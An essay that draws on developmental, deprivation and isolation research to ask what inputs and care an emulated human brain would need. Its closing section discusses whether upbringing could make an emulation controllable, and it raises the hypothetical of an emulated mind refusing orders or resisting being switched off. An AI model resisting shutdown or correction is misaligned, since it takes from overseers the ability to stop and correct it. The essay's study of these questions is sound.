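Carers may not need to see for a child to learn about other minds. Wysocka, Haman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*, found no difference in theory of mind between sighted children with blind parents and those with sighted parents. The lack of eye contact probably doesn't hold these children back because their parents communicate in other ways and the children also meet people who can see.

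### Children who first saw clearly at ten

A child with cataracts in both eyes from early infancy sees little more than blurred light and shadow. Surgeons in rich countries usually remove the cataracts within months, but some children in India and Ethiopia wait for years. Two research projects have arranged surgery for these children and then studied how they learn to see.

Zohary, Harari and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze following requires early visual experience*, tested whether such children follow other people's gaze, a skill that many psychologists consider an early step towards theory of mind. A face on a touchscreen turned or moved its eyes to one side. A moment later a balloon appeared on the left or right, and the child had to touch it quickly. A child who follows gaze should be faster when the balloon appears where the face is looking. The table gives this advantage in milliseconds.

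| Group | After a head turn | After an eye movement |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted children, shown blurred images | 42 | 52 |
| Children treated within months of birth | 30 | 40 |
| Children treated at about age 11 | 60 | 1.5 |

Children who had surgery late followed head turns as well as anyone but ignored eye movements, although the researchers had first checked that they could see the eyes move. When ten of them had to touch the balloon that a person was looking at, all ten succeeded when the person turned their head, but only three did when the person moved only their eyes.

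Zohary and colleagues explain this with a computer model of how babies learn to follow gaze without a teacher. When people move an object by hand, they are usually looking at it. The model detects such moments and links the appearance of the face with the direction of the object. Through a dense cataract, a child can see which way a head is pointing but not where the pupils are, so only the head becomes a cue. After surgery the pupils are visible, but the children look at people's eyes less than others do and don't seem to learn the link between pupil position and gaze direction.

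*Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* (Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with India's Project Prakash. Eight people aged 7 to 20 heard a foreign word, saw four objects and had to choose the one a man was looking at. They saw him in still photographs, then in videos where he turned towards the object, then in photographs again. A month after surgery, the five who were tested around the time of their operation did better with the videos, and then with the second photographs too. They had learned something from the movement that they could apply to a still face. This is encouraging, but the group was tiny, and the man's whole head, not only his eyes, pointed at the object.

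The ability to read a social scene seems harder to recover. *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience* (Naveh, Attias and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 Ethiopian children who had surgery between the ages of 4 and 15. In the main test, 24 judged whether two animated figures were being friendly or aggressive. They did better than chance, but scored about 17 percentage points lower than sighted Ethiopian children who saw blurrier versions of the videos. They were also worse at telling from posture whether somebody was angry or afraid. Sixteen retook the test 10 to 25 months later and had not improved.

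Other abilities recover well or never depended on early sight. Within months of surgery, children in the Ethiopian group learned to combine sight and touch to judge an object's size. *Active Vision in Sight Recovery Individuals* (Ossandón, Zerr and colleagues, 2022) found that ten people treated late moved their eyes around a picture in much the usual way, although their gaze was unsteady.

These children differ from their comparison groups in more than their early blindness. Many grew up poor and without suitable schooling, and their vision remained well below normal after surgery. Showing sighted children blurred pictures accounts for only some of these differences, because those children have had years of practice with sharp faces. The tests also measure how well the children read people by sight, and a child who misreads someone's angry posture may still understand that he is angry when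 she hears his voice.

Builders can use these figures to make a rough estimate of how sharp a virtual nursery should be. Before surgery, the children in Zohary and colleagues' study could make out at most 1.1 cycles per degree, or about one pair of light and dark stripes in each degree of the visual field. Afterwards they could make out 6.1. A baby of three to six months can make out 4 to 8, which is enough to see where somebody's eyes are pointing from a metre away. An image needs at least two pixels for each pair of stripes, so a view 100 degrees wide would need about 1,200 pixels across to match the children's sight after surgery. If the same view were only 220 pixels across, an emulated baby would see roughly what the children saw through their cataracts. It might learn to follow the turn of a person's head but never the direction of their eyes, and its operators might not notice for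 years.

### Deaf children who met language late

Deaf children born to signing parents pick up sign language as hearing children pick up speech. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some don't encounter a full language until they start school. Richardson and colleagues summarise several comparisons in which these late learners understood false beliefs later than both hearing children and deaf children who had signed from birth. The same delay appears in tests that use little or no language, so trouble understanding the question doesn't fully explain it.

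This is strong evidence because both groups of children are deaf, so deafness can't explain the difference between them. But late learners miss bedtime stories, arguments at dinner and explanations of why a relative is angry, as well as words and grammar, and their parents may find it hard to comfort or discipline them.

Brain scans show the same difference. In most children, the right temporoparietal junction becomes more selective with age, responding more to people's thoughts than to other facts about them, such as their looks or relatives. This selectivity develops later in children who learned to sign late. Richardson and colleagues used the same measure and found no reliable difference between blind and sighted children, but with only 17 blind children, they could have missed a small one.

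In the late 1970s, deaf children who had lived apart came together in new schools in Managua, Nicaragua, and began to create a sign language. Children who arrived later learned it from them and made it richer. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave both generations a false-belief test that needed little language. The older signers, by then adults, had few signs for mental states such as knowing and believing, and did badly on the test. The younger signers did better. Over the next two years, the older signers whose language developed further also got better at understanding false beliefs.

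The older signers had been around other people all their lives, so ordinary social experience had not been enough. Their late improvement also suggests that no critical period had closed. The groups were small, though, and the generations differed in schooling as well as language. Some of the improvement could have come from retaking the test.

Researchers have several ideas about why language matters so much. A word like "think" gives a child a label for something invisible. Grammar might also help. The sentence "She thinks the biscuits are in the cupboard" can be true even if the cupboard is empty, so learning to use such sentences may be practice for understanding false beliefs. Or conversation may matter most, because it repeatedly shows children that people know different things. The studies of late signers can't easily separate these influences, because the children who missed one usually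 missed the others.

Pollak and Gunnar (2025), in *What Developmental Science Has to Say about Caregiving*, report that deaf children of hearing parents quickly reach the usual vocabulary for their age if they are exposed to sign language early, ideally in their first months. An emulated child could probably learn from either speech or sign. Leaving emulated children to talk only to one another would be riskier, because they might, like the first pupils in Managua, create a language that worked well for games and chores but had few words for thoughts.

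### Why Genie and Victor prove little

Popular accounts of deprivation often rely on the cases of two children, Victor and Genie. Victor, a boy of about 12, came out of the woods in Aveyron in southern France in 1800. The physician Jean Itard spent about five years teaching him, but he never learned to speak. Genie's father kept her shut in a room in California from early childhood until 1970, when she was 13. She later learned many words but little grammar.

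Neither case shows what the lack of language did by itself. Genie also went without company, movement and adequate food, and suffered violence. Nobody knows how Victor lived before he was found, or how long he had lived that way. There was also no twin or comparison group to show how either child would have developed in an ordinary home.

Selection makes these cases harder to interpret, because disabled children may be more likely to be abandoned or hidden. If 2% of children had a serious developmental disability, and parents were 50 times as likely to abandon or hide them as other children, about half of all abandoned and hidden children would have been disabled from the start. These figures are invented, but some of Victor's contemporaries suspected that his parents had abandoned him because of a disability, and Genie's father believed that she was disabled. If such a child never learns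 to speak, the cause may be a lack of exposure to language, an inability to learn it, or both.

### The orphanage trial in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to foster care or institutional care at random, which no other study has done. It began in 2001, when Romania had hardly any foster care, and recruited children from all six of Bucharest's institutions for the very young. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how a paediatrician first excluded children with conditions such as genetic syndromes and fetal alcohol syndrome. The researchers then drew names from a hat. Of the 136 children, who were 22 months old on average, half went to foster families whom the researchers had recruited and trained, and half stayed in institutional care. Another 72 children who had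 always lived with their families served as a comparison.

The institutions generally fed, washed and changed the children, but on a timetable, with many children per staff member and frequent shift changes. The children mainly lacked an adult who knew them individually and responded to them.

Foster care helped most with attachment, the bond that makes a child seek out a particular person when frightened or hurt. At three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of those in institutional care and about two-thirds of those raised by their families. At four and a half, the foster children's average IQ was 81, compared with 73 for the institutional group and 109 for the family group.

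Children placed earlier did better. Those who joined a foster family before 18 months had an average IQ of about 94 at three and a half, compared with about 80 for those who joined after their second birthday. Secure attachment was also more common among children placed before they were two. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, between children who got a foster family and those who did not, because only that was randomly assigned. The children placed late were older when the study began.

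Many children in institutions were friendly to anybody. In one test, a stranger came to the door and invited the child for a walk. Children raised by their families almost never went, while many of those in institutional care did. Foster care reduced this indiscriminate friendliness, but some children kept it even after they had become attached to a foster parent.

Attention and self-control recovered much less. In both institutional groups, inattention and overactivity stayed common, and the children found it harder to hold back a response or keep a plan in mind. Brain scans between ages 8 and 11 showed less grey matter, which contains the neurons' cell bodies, whether or not the child had gone to a foster family. The foster children's white matter, the long fibres between brain regions, was more like that of children who had never lived in an institution.

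Later follow-ups found further benefits. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster group was less irritable in adolescence. Stressful events also appeared to do less harm to the foster group's mental health at age 16. But *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that at the most recent follow-up, at an average age of 22.6, the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those who had stayed in institutional care, possibly because they had gained weight quickly once their care improved.

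The later results are harder to interpret because the groups didn't stay separate. The researchers didn't prevent any child from leaving an institution when they could, and many left. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* adds that some foster placements broke down. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children across the two groups had spent anywhere from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution. If living with a family raised a score by ten points, and half of the institutional group had since gained that full benefit, the trial would find a difference of only five points. So the later comparisons probably understate the effect of living with a family.

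Researchers have also lost touch with some of the children. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* covers 89 of the original 136 at about age 18. A review, *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, rated all six Bucharest reports it examined as raising some concerns about bias.

### Romanian children adopted in England

The English and Romanian Adoptees study used a natural experiment that came close to random assignment. When Romania's dictatorship fell in 1989, foreign families began to adopt children from Romanian institutions. Most of these children had entered in their first weeks of life, before anyone could have noticed a subtle disability. How long they stayed depended largely on their age when the regime fell.

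The study compared 165 Romanian children who arrived in Britain before they were three and a half with 52 children adopted within Britain by the age of six months. Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution grew up much like the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer were more likely to be inattentive, overactive, too friendly with strangers, and socially awkward in ways that resembled autism. Many still had these problems in their early twenties. Their intelligence test scores, which were low at first, had mostly caught up by then, and about a fifth of this group had no serious problems at any age.

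Sixty-seven of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones had brain scans between the ages of 23 and 28. The Romanians' brains were 8.6% smaller on average, and each extra month in an institution was associated with about 3 cubic centimetres less brain volume.

These children had good homes for twenty years, so the results show that a later change of surroundings doesn't repair everything. The damage can't be attributed to loneliness alone, because many of the children arrived severely malnourished and conditions in these institutions were worse than in Bucharest's a decade later. The differences in brain size remained when the researchers tried to allow for this. Families may also have chosen the children who looked healthiest, which would make the effects of institutional care appear smaller than they were.

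The six-month limit comes from one group of children in one kind of institution, and the Bucharest results suggest that it differs between abilities, so it is not a deadline for an emulated infant.

### What neglect does to independence

None of these studies measured independence directly, and IQ and brain size are weak evidence of it. Some of the other results are more relevant. A person who can't hold a plan in mind or resist a distraction will struggle to act on her own aims, however clearly she has formed them. Indiscriminate friendliness is also relevant, because a child who will walk off with anyone isn't judging whom to trust. An emulation with this trait would follow a thief as readily as its operator, though someone who wanted it to be obedient might mistake the trait for success.

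To form aims, children also have to learn what their actions achieve. At about age 12, children who had spent more of their lives in institutions were worse at learning which cues led to a reward, and this seemed to account for some of their depression and social problems. Pollak and Gunnar think responsive care teaches a child that she can make things happen. They describe one-year-olds who laughed when they switched on a noisy toy monkey themselves, but often cried when it started on its own. In an institution that runs to a timetable, crying doesn't bring food any sooner. A nursery program that met an emulated baby's every need on schedule would have the same fault.

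### Whether attachment needs a body

Researchers proposed a theory in 2018 that could explain why food and warmth from a changing staff are not enough. Under this theory, babies may not need the inborn brain system for bonding with people that many scientists assume they have. A human baby can't feed itself, keep warm or calm down alone, so other people have to regulate its body. Each time somebody feeds it when it is hungry, its brain learns that this person's face, voice and smell predict relief. Over thousands of such episodes, people become the most important things in its world, and its brain develops around predicting them.

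A simple learning rule, which is not part of the theory itself, illustrates the idea. Let V be how strongly the baby expects relief from a certain person, and r the relief that it actually gets. After each episode the expectation moves part of the way towards the result:

V<sub>n+1</sub> = V<sub>n</sub> + α(r − V<sub>n</sub>)

If V starts at zero, then after n episodes it is

V<sub>n</sub> = r × (1 − (1 − α)<sup>n</sup>)

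With r = 1 and α = 0.05, fifty feeds by the same person bring V to 0.92. If ten people share those feeds equally, each gives five, and V reaches only 0.23 for each of them. The baby gets just as much milk but doesn't value anyone very much. If the baby is never hungry or cold, r is zero and V never rises.

Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, propose that babies who can't yet talk already think of care as a special kind of close, unequal and generous relationship. They point to experiments that measure how long babies look at events, since babies look longer at what surprises them. At five months, a baby who has repeatedly seen a hand reach for a ball looks longer when the hand reaches for a bear in the ball's old place, which suggests the baby understood the reach as aimed at the ball. Infants also seem to expect a large character in a close relationship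 to respond to a small one's distress more than the other way round.

These experiments show that babies interpret people's actions in fairly abstract terms, but the babies had already had months of care. They could have learned what to expect from being fed and comforted, which would fit the bodily theory. The Bucharest findings don't settle the question either, because a baby born looking for one devoted carer would also do badly with a rota of strangers. Harlow's infant monkeys preferred a cloth figure to a wire one that gave milk, so food can't be the whole explanation, but clinging to something soft may also regulate the body.

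Builders could not make an emulated infant "never hungry" simply by leaving hunger out. The brain judges how much energy the body has stored partly from leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. People born without working leptin are ravenous from infancy, however much they eat. An emulated infant whose software supplied no leptin signal might therefore feel that it was starving. Its builders would have to choose some setting for hunger, even if they gave no thought to attachment.

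They could fix the signals at "full and warm", or let the infant get hungry and have the software feed it automatically. Either way, its carers' faces would predict nothing about its body. Attachment might still form, because a faithfully emulated brain would also become frightened, tired and bored, and a carer could help with all of these. If that comfort were worth a third as much as relief from hunger and cold, then by the rule above, attachment would level off at a third of its usual strength. Nobody knows the real proportion, but if Thomas and colleagues are right, it may hardly matter, as long as the infant can see that somebody is looking after it.

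The safer choice would be to simulate mild bodily needs and have a few familiar carers meet them. The theory doesn't require real suffering, because the infant only has to feel better after the carer comes. Ten minutes of growing appetite might be enough, as long as the carer came when the infant called and was the one who relieved the hunger.

### Which inputs an emulated child could do without

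Children seem able to learn to understand other people's beliefs without sight. Most blind children do so, though with a delay, and blind adults' brains process beliefs in much the usual way. Sight seems much harder to replace for reading eyes and gestures, and supplying sharp vision later may not help. An emulated child who would one day work with people face to face should therefore have good vision from the start, but one who would only talk with them could probably manage without it.

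Nothing in these studies fully replaced language. The older Nicaraguan signers had parents, company and good eyesight, but they did not reliably understand false beliefs. They apparently came to do so by learning more language. The form of the language seems to matter little, and a lack of early language may be easier to repair than a lack of care.

Foster and adoptive parents can raise secure children, and blind parents can raise sighted ones, so caregivers are replaceable to some extent. But food, warmth and a clean bed did not make up for the lack of a familiar person who responded to the child. Moving to a good home later did more to repair attachment and IQ than attention and self-control. It is much less certain whether a child's development also depends on having bodily needs that someone meets.

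All of this evidence comes from children who had another way to learn what they had missed. Blind children rely on what people tell them, and deaf children who lack a language can still watch faces. If an operator cut both sight and language to save computing power, an emulated child would have neither way to learn and would probably do much worse than either group.

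## Adults cut off from their senses, their bodies or other people

Even with an adult's knowledge, an emulation could wake up with nothing to see and nobody to talk to if its builders started it before connecting any senses or gave it only a crude virtual world. The closest human cases are adults who suddenly lost their usual input through experiments, injury, illness or isolation.

### The McGill experiments

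In June 1951, defence officials and researchers from Canada, the United States and Britain met secretly in a Montreal hotel to discuss brainwashing. According to Canada's History, intelligence agencies believed the Soviets and the Chinese had found new ways to make people give false confessions. Donald Hebb, the head of psychology at McGill University, thought isolation from normal perception might be part of the method and set out to study it.

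William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid students $20 a day to lie on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves with cardboard cuffs that dulled their sense of touch. They heard little except the hum of a fan. They could eat on request and leave at any time. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* reported that some quit after one day and others lasted six.

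Most students slept at first, then grew restless, whistled and talked to themselves. They tried to think about their studies, but their thoughts wandered. They did badly at anagrams, arithmetic and tests of verbal fluency, though they could still repeat strings of digits. Many also hallucinated. About two-thirds saw lights, dots or geometric patterns, and the rest saw whole scenes, such as a procession of squirrels with sacks marching across snow. The students couldn't stop the hallucinations at will. When they came out, walls seemed to bulge and people seemed to change size.

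The researchers also played recordings arguing that psychic phenomena are real. The isolated students came to believe more strongly in ghosts and clairvoyance, and the effect persisted two weeks later. If an adult scan reacted the same way, whoever first spoke to it after a long silence would have unusual influence over it.

### Milder results in other laboratories

*Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972) reviewed two decades of this research. People isolated for up to 14 days in Zubek's own laboratory in Manitoba never saw the bulging walls, and neither did people in laboratories in several other countries, a difference nobody has explained.

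The share of people who hallucinated depended largely on the definition of hallucination. In 1967 Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in the dark and quiet for three days, and 74% said they had seen something, such as lights or familiar objects. But 23% had seen something they couldn't control, and only 2% had also believed, at least at first, that it was real.

For the largest experiment, Myers, Murphy and colleagues asked 551 soldiers to spend four days alone in a dark, silent room, and 401 volunteered (*Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, 1966). The researchers picked 176 at random for isolation, and an equal number lived fairly normally as a comparison group. Of the isolated men, 65 (37%) asked to leave early, mostly because they were bored and restless. After their release, the men rated how stressed they had felt in the room on a scale from 0 ("wonderful")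 to the nineties ("scared stiff"). Their average was about 50, close to "indifferent", while the comparison group's was about 24.

The isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as listening for a signal. Simple propaganda mainly influenced the less intelligent men. Many reported vivid images, but so did men from the comparison group after only a short time in the dark, so days without input can't have been the cause. Losing track of time was a bigger problem. After four hours, the men who would later leave early thought on average that nearly eight had passed, while those who stayed thought it was about five. A clock would probably be one of the kindest things to give an emulation that has no senses yet.

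Some of the distress came from what people expected. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 people alone in an ordinary lit room for four hours. Half of them first signed a release form and saw a tray of emergency medicines and a panic button, while the others were told they were the control group. The first group showed more symptoms of sensory deprivation, although the experiment hadn't restricted their senses. Myers and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 120 other soldiers to predict, after half an hour in the room, what four days there would be like. The soldiers predicted the general bad mood well, but only 5 of 23 specific kinds of experience. So expectation probably explains some of the general unhappiness and less of the specific experiences. It also can't easily explain the visions of the first McGill students, because neither they nor the experimenters expected any.

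Today people pay to float in warm salt water in the dark. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2018) had 50 people with anxiety and related disorders do this for an hour, and most came out calmer. The study had no comparison treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from expectation. Still, people can clearly tolerate an hour of this when they know what is happening and can climb out. In an earlier, stricter version, people had to lie still in a water tank, and nobody lasted much longer than eight hours.

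An adult's emulation that woke without senses might not know what was happening and would have no way to end the experience. Its builders could explain the plan to the donor, but they would need to do so well before the scan, since the emulation may not remember the final hours before it. They could also give the emulation a way to ask for a pause.

But none of these experiments was as extreme as an emulation with no input at all. Zubek points out that people in a dark tank still feel the water and hear their own breathing and heartbeat. A week of diffuse light and constant noise impaired people's arithmetic, abstract reasoning and spatial skills, while a week of darkness and silence had almost no effect on the same tests. Sending random signals to an emulation's sensory nerves until real input was ready might therefore do more harm than sending none.

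### Missing bodies

People who lose an arm or a leg usually go on feeling it. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a thesis from Hebb's group, cites a survey of 1,576 amputations, nearly 93% of which were followed by such a phantom limb. Some people could bend the phantom fingers or still felt a ring on one of them. Estimates of how many felt pain varied widely, up to 75%. Doane thought that brain areas behave abnormally when they stop receiving varied signals, and that this causes both phantom limbs and the visions of people who lose their sight. An emulation of an adult, run without a body, would therefore probably still feel that it had one, possibly a painful one.

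An emulation that had never had a body might feel one too. In 1997, Ronald Melzack and colleagues found that about a fifth of the people they studied who were born without a limb felt a phantom one, as did about half of those who had lost a limb before the age of six. Doane describes a report on 24 children that instead found no phantoms after amputations before that age, which suggested that the sense of a limb has to be learned.

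The brain also keeps its map of a lost limb. Hunter Schone and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards, and found that the brain area representing the hand hardly changed. An emulation of an adult could probably go some time without hands and still use virtual ones later, although the study followed only three people.

Damage to the spinal cord high in the neck cuts off nearly all feeling and movement below it. If emotions depended on sensations from the body, these injuries should dull them. In 1966 George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries, who said their anger and fear had weakened, especially if the injury was high. But Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) found that people with such injuries still had strong emotions, and many felt some of them more intensely than before. The evidence suggests that emotions survive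 these injuries, but these people could still feel and move their faces, and they still had their hormones and the vagus nerve, which connects the heart and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. An emulation with no body would have none of these.

Breathing may matter more to an emulation than limbs. Robert Banzett and colleagues (1990) temporarily paralysed volunteers, kept them on a ventilator and raised the carbon dioxide in their blood. Despite the paralysis, the volunteers felt an urgent need for air. As with the hunger signal leptin, the software would have to give the brain some carbon dioxide level. If that level were wrong, the emulation could feel that it was suffocating for as long as it ran.

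People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, lose almost all movement but remain conscious and can generally see, hear and feel. Most can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association and could use the answers of 65. Of these, 47 (72%) said they were happy and 18 unhappy. People who had lived with the condition for longer were more likely to say they were happy.

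The unhappiest patients may not have replied. If everyone whose answers are missing was unhappy, only 28% of those contacted were happy, though that assumption is surely too pessimistic. Even 28% is enough to show that a person can live well with almost no control over their body. But these patients had senses, people who cared for them and a way to communicate. The unhappy ones were also more often dissatisfied with how much speech they had recovered. Builders who can't finish everything at once should therefore probably give an emulation hearing, sight and a means of communication before working legs.

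### Missing company

An emulated adult could have an excellent virtual body and still be alone. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 adults spend ten hours alone, without phones or other contact, and on another day go ten hours without food. After each session, the volunteers looked at pictures in a brain scanner. After the time alone, a part of the midbrain involved in motivation responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to pictures of food after the fast. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, the response to social pictures was weaker in people who had already been lonely for a long time.

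A sociable donor's emulation would probably start to miss people within its first day, though the feeling would be fairly mild. In the laboratory part of *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, loneliness rose with each hour people spent alone, but the effect of going without food on hunger was almost twice as large.

Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica live for months with restricted company. Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station and found that part of the hippocampus had shrunk by about 7%. Each of them had eight companions, so the monotonous surroundings may have mattered as much as loneliness. Lawrence Palinkas found no lasting harm to health in a follow-up of US Navy personnel, and those who had wintered in Antarctica later went to hospital less often than similar men who had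 not. Both groups had passed a strict selection and knew when they would go home.

Prisoners in solitary confinement have seldom chosen it, and they do much worse. Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) examined almost 250,000 stays in New York City's jails. Only about 7% of the stays included solitary confinement, but they accounted for 53% of all acts of self-harm. Self-harm was therefore roughly 14 times as common per stay as in stays without solitary. But jails often send people to solitary because they are violent or disturbed, and people who stay in jail longer have more time to break rules and to hurt themselves. When the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity, serious mental illness and length of stay, the ratio fell to about seven. Some prisoners also hurt themselves to get out of solitary, so part of the remaining difference may reflect protest against isolation more than mental decline.

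Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues (2010) followed about 250 prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that most of those in solitary did not get worse. Critics replied that the study relied heavily on prisoners' own reports and that some of the comparison group had also spent time in isolation. Solitary confinement probably harms many people, but nobody knows how much of the damage in these figures is due to it.

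The contrast between polar crews and prisoners may be more useful for understanding emulations than either result alone. A carefully chosen donor who agreed to a few months with little company, and knew the end date, might cope well. An emulation that found itself alone without warning would be closer to the prisoner. If it ran a thousand times faster than its operators, it could be alone even while they were talking to it.

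### Islands of awareness

An emulation without senses or a body might not be conscious at all, in which case it would not be unhappy. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini introduce the idea of an "island of awareness", a stream of experience that is not shaped by sensation and cannot be expressed through movement. Most theories of consciousness allow for such islands, but some rule them out because they treat the body and surroundings as part of what makes a mind conscious.

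People can stay conscious after losing most of these connections:

| Condition | Input from the senses | Control of movement | Evidence of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Mostly normal | Usually only the eyes | Patients communicate |
| Dreaming | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | People describe dreams on waking |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | Blocked at some doses | None | Some people recall vivid experiences |
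| Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome | Greatly reduced | None | Some patients remember being conscious |
| Surgically disconnected cortex | None, or only smell | None | Nobody can report on it |

Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain, comes closest to an emulation with no senses attached. In rare, extreme cases, patients can't move even their eyes, and doctors may mistake them for brain-dead. Their brains are intact, and some who recover say they were vividly conscious in an altered state. Many patients with the syndrome also report intense dreams and hallucinations. If an emulation can be conscious at all, it could probably be conscious without senses or movement too, but it couldn't tell anyone.

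None of these patients is a true island, because they keep some connections or can regain them. Bayne and colleagues suggest three possible examples of true islands: brains kept working outside the skull, clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and cortex that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain. In 2019 researchers restored many cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death. They saw no coordinated activity across the brain, but the solution they used contained a drug that suppressed it, so the result is little evidence either way about awareness. Disconnected human cortex is easier to study because it remains in a living person's head.

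### Recordings from disconnected cortex

Some children have severe epilepsy that begins in one half of the brain. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect the damaged half but leave it in place with its blood supply. The other half is still enough for the child to be awake and talk.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The researchers measured how quickly the power of the signal, P, falls as its frequency, f, rises. The relationship is roughly

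P(f) = c × f<sup>β</sup>

where c is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −2, activity at 1 cycle per second has 100 times the power of activity at 10 cycles per second. If β is −3, it has 1,000 times the power. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, as slow waves take over.

After surgery, β fell to values typical of deep sleep in the isolated cortex of all ten children, while it stayed close to waking values in the connected half. The slow waves persisted in recordings made up to almost three years later. They were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep and came without sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

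Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Massimini, who worked on the study, told Scientific American in *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that this inference is "not watertight". Some people woken from deep sleep report dreams, and people with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves.

Brain imaging is more ambiguous. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, examined eight isolated hemispheres in which a network linked to daydreaming and memory had escaped serious damage. Activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people, but its usual tendency to move in the opposite direction to activity in other areas was weaker. The network also persists in deep sleep and under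 anaesthesia, so its presence doesn't show that anyone is daydreaming. The electrical recordings are better evidence, and they suggest something like dreamless sleep.

An emulation without senses would not necessarily sleep too, because the surgery cut the cortex off from the thalamus and brainstem, which keep it awake, as well as from the eyes and ears. The healthy half lost its links to the other hemisphere but kept those deeper connections, and it did not slow down significantly. A whole-brain emulation would include the thalamus and brainstem, so it would be more like a patient with Guillain–Barré syndrome than like isolated cortex. If its cortex did produce constant slow waves, the builders should first suspect that they had modelled the brainstem badly.

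Operators could also test for awareness without asking the emulation anything. The perturbational complexity index measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. A complex response that spreads through many regions suggests consciousness, while a simple or local one suggests its absence. The index detects consciousness in people who are dreaming or under ketamine. In software, operators could stimulate any group of neurons and record all the others, but they would still rely on a threshold that researchers set using living brains.

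### Whether deprivation makes uploading hopeless

An article in The Conversation argues from Hebb's experiments that an uploaded brain would go insane without an artificial body that can sense and act. It adds that current robotic bodies are poor copies of ours. According to the article, most of the students in Hebb's experiments gave up within two or three days because they could no longer think coherently. The article says the CIA paid for the original study, but a 1957 article in Scientific American names Canada's Defence Research Board as the funder.

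The article is right that builders should not leave an emulation permanently without senses, but it overstates how certain the danger is. Nearly two-thirds of the soldiers in the largest experiment stayed for the full four days, and only one or two of the isolated men still felt tense the following day. A short wait without senses is therefore unlikely to cause insanity. It is still reasonable to fear that a long one would, because nobody has tested months of deprivation on healthy volunteers.

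Deprivation is also a reason not to start an emulation without sensory input. Builders could supply that input, and it might not have to be very good. Zubek describes experiments in which physical exercise or meaningful sounds and sights during isolation reduced the mental impairment. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve through about two dozen electrodes, in place of thousands of sensory cells, yet many adults who have gone deaf learn to follow speech with them. They usually need weeks or months of practice, so an emulation would need working plasticity to do the same.

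However, a person with a cochlear implant still has normal eyes, skin, muscles and lungs. Nobody has ever lived entirely on artificial input, and several crude senses together might be much harder to bear than one. The McGill students had plenty of light and noise, but it did them little good because it carried no information. A virtual body's signals to the brain would have to change sensibly when the emulation moves, and no experiment shows how detailed those signals must be for someone to stay well for years.

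Builders could at least find problems with an adult scan gradually. They could run it for a few subjective minutes with hearing and a voice, ask what felt wrong, then pause it and fix the problem before continuing. An emulated newborn couldn't tell them that the colours were strange or that it was short of breath.

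## Whether upbringing could make an emulation controllable

An operator who decides what an emulated child sees, whom it meets and how fast its mind runs might hope to control the adult it becomes. Controlling an emulation means being able to predict what it will do, correct it and stop it. Raising it to be kind isn't enough, because a kind person may still refuse an order or resist being switched off. Whether operators could get this control is a separate question from whether they would have a right to it.

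Most writing on the subject is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could match people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some researchers want to build AGI that learns as brains do without copying anyone's brain. Their arguments apply only partly to emulations, because a faithful emulation would inherit human drives as well as a human way of learning.

### An ordinary upbringing

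The most attractive plan is to bring the emulated child up well. Jilk, in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, wants AGI to be "educated and reared much like a human child". The argument for doing this with an emulation is that people get their values from inborn drives and from experience. On this view, a faithful emulation has the drives and good carers can supply the experience, so it will grow up with ordinary human values, which are good enough to make it safe.

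Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, accepts that values come from both drives and experience but thinks people underrate the drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, picks up knowledge and skills during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the drives that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes argues that love alone can't supply missing drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate homes, and the stories often end with terrible injuries.

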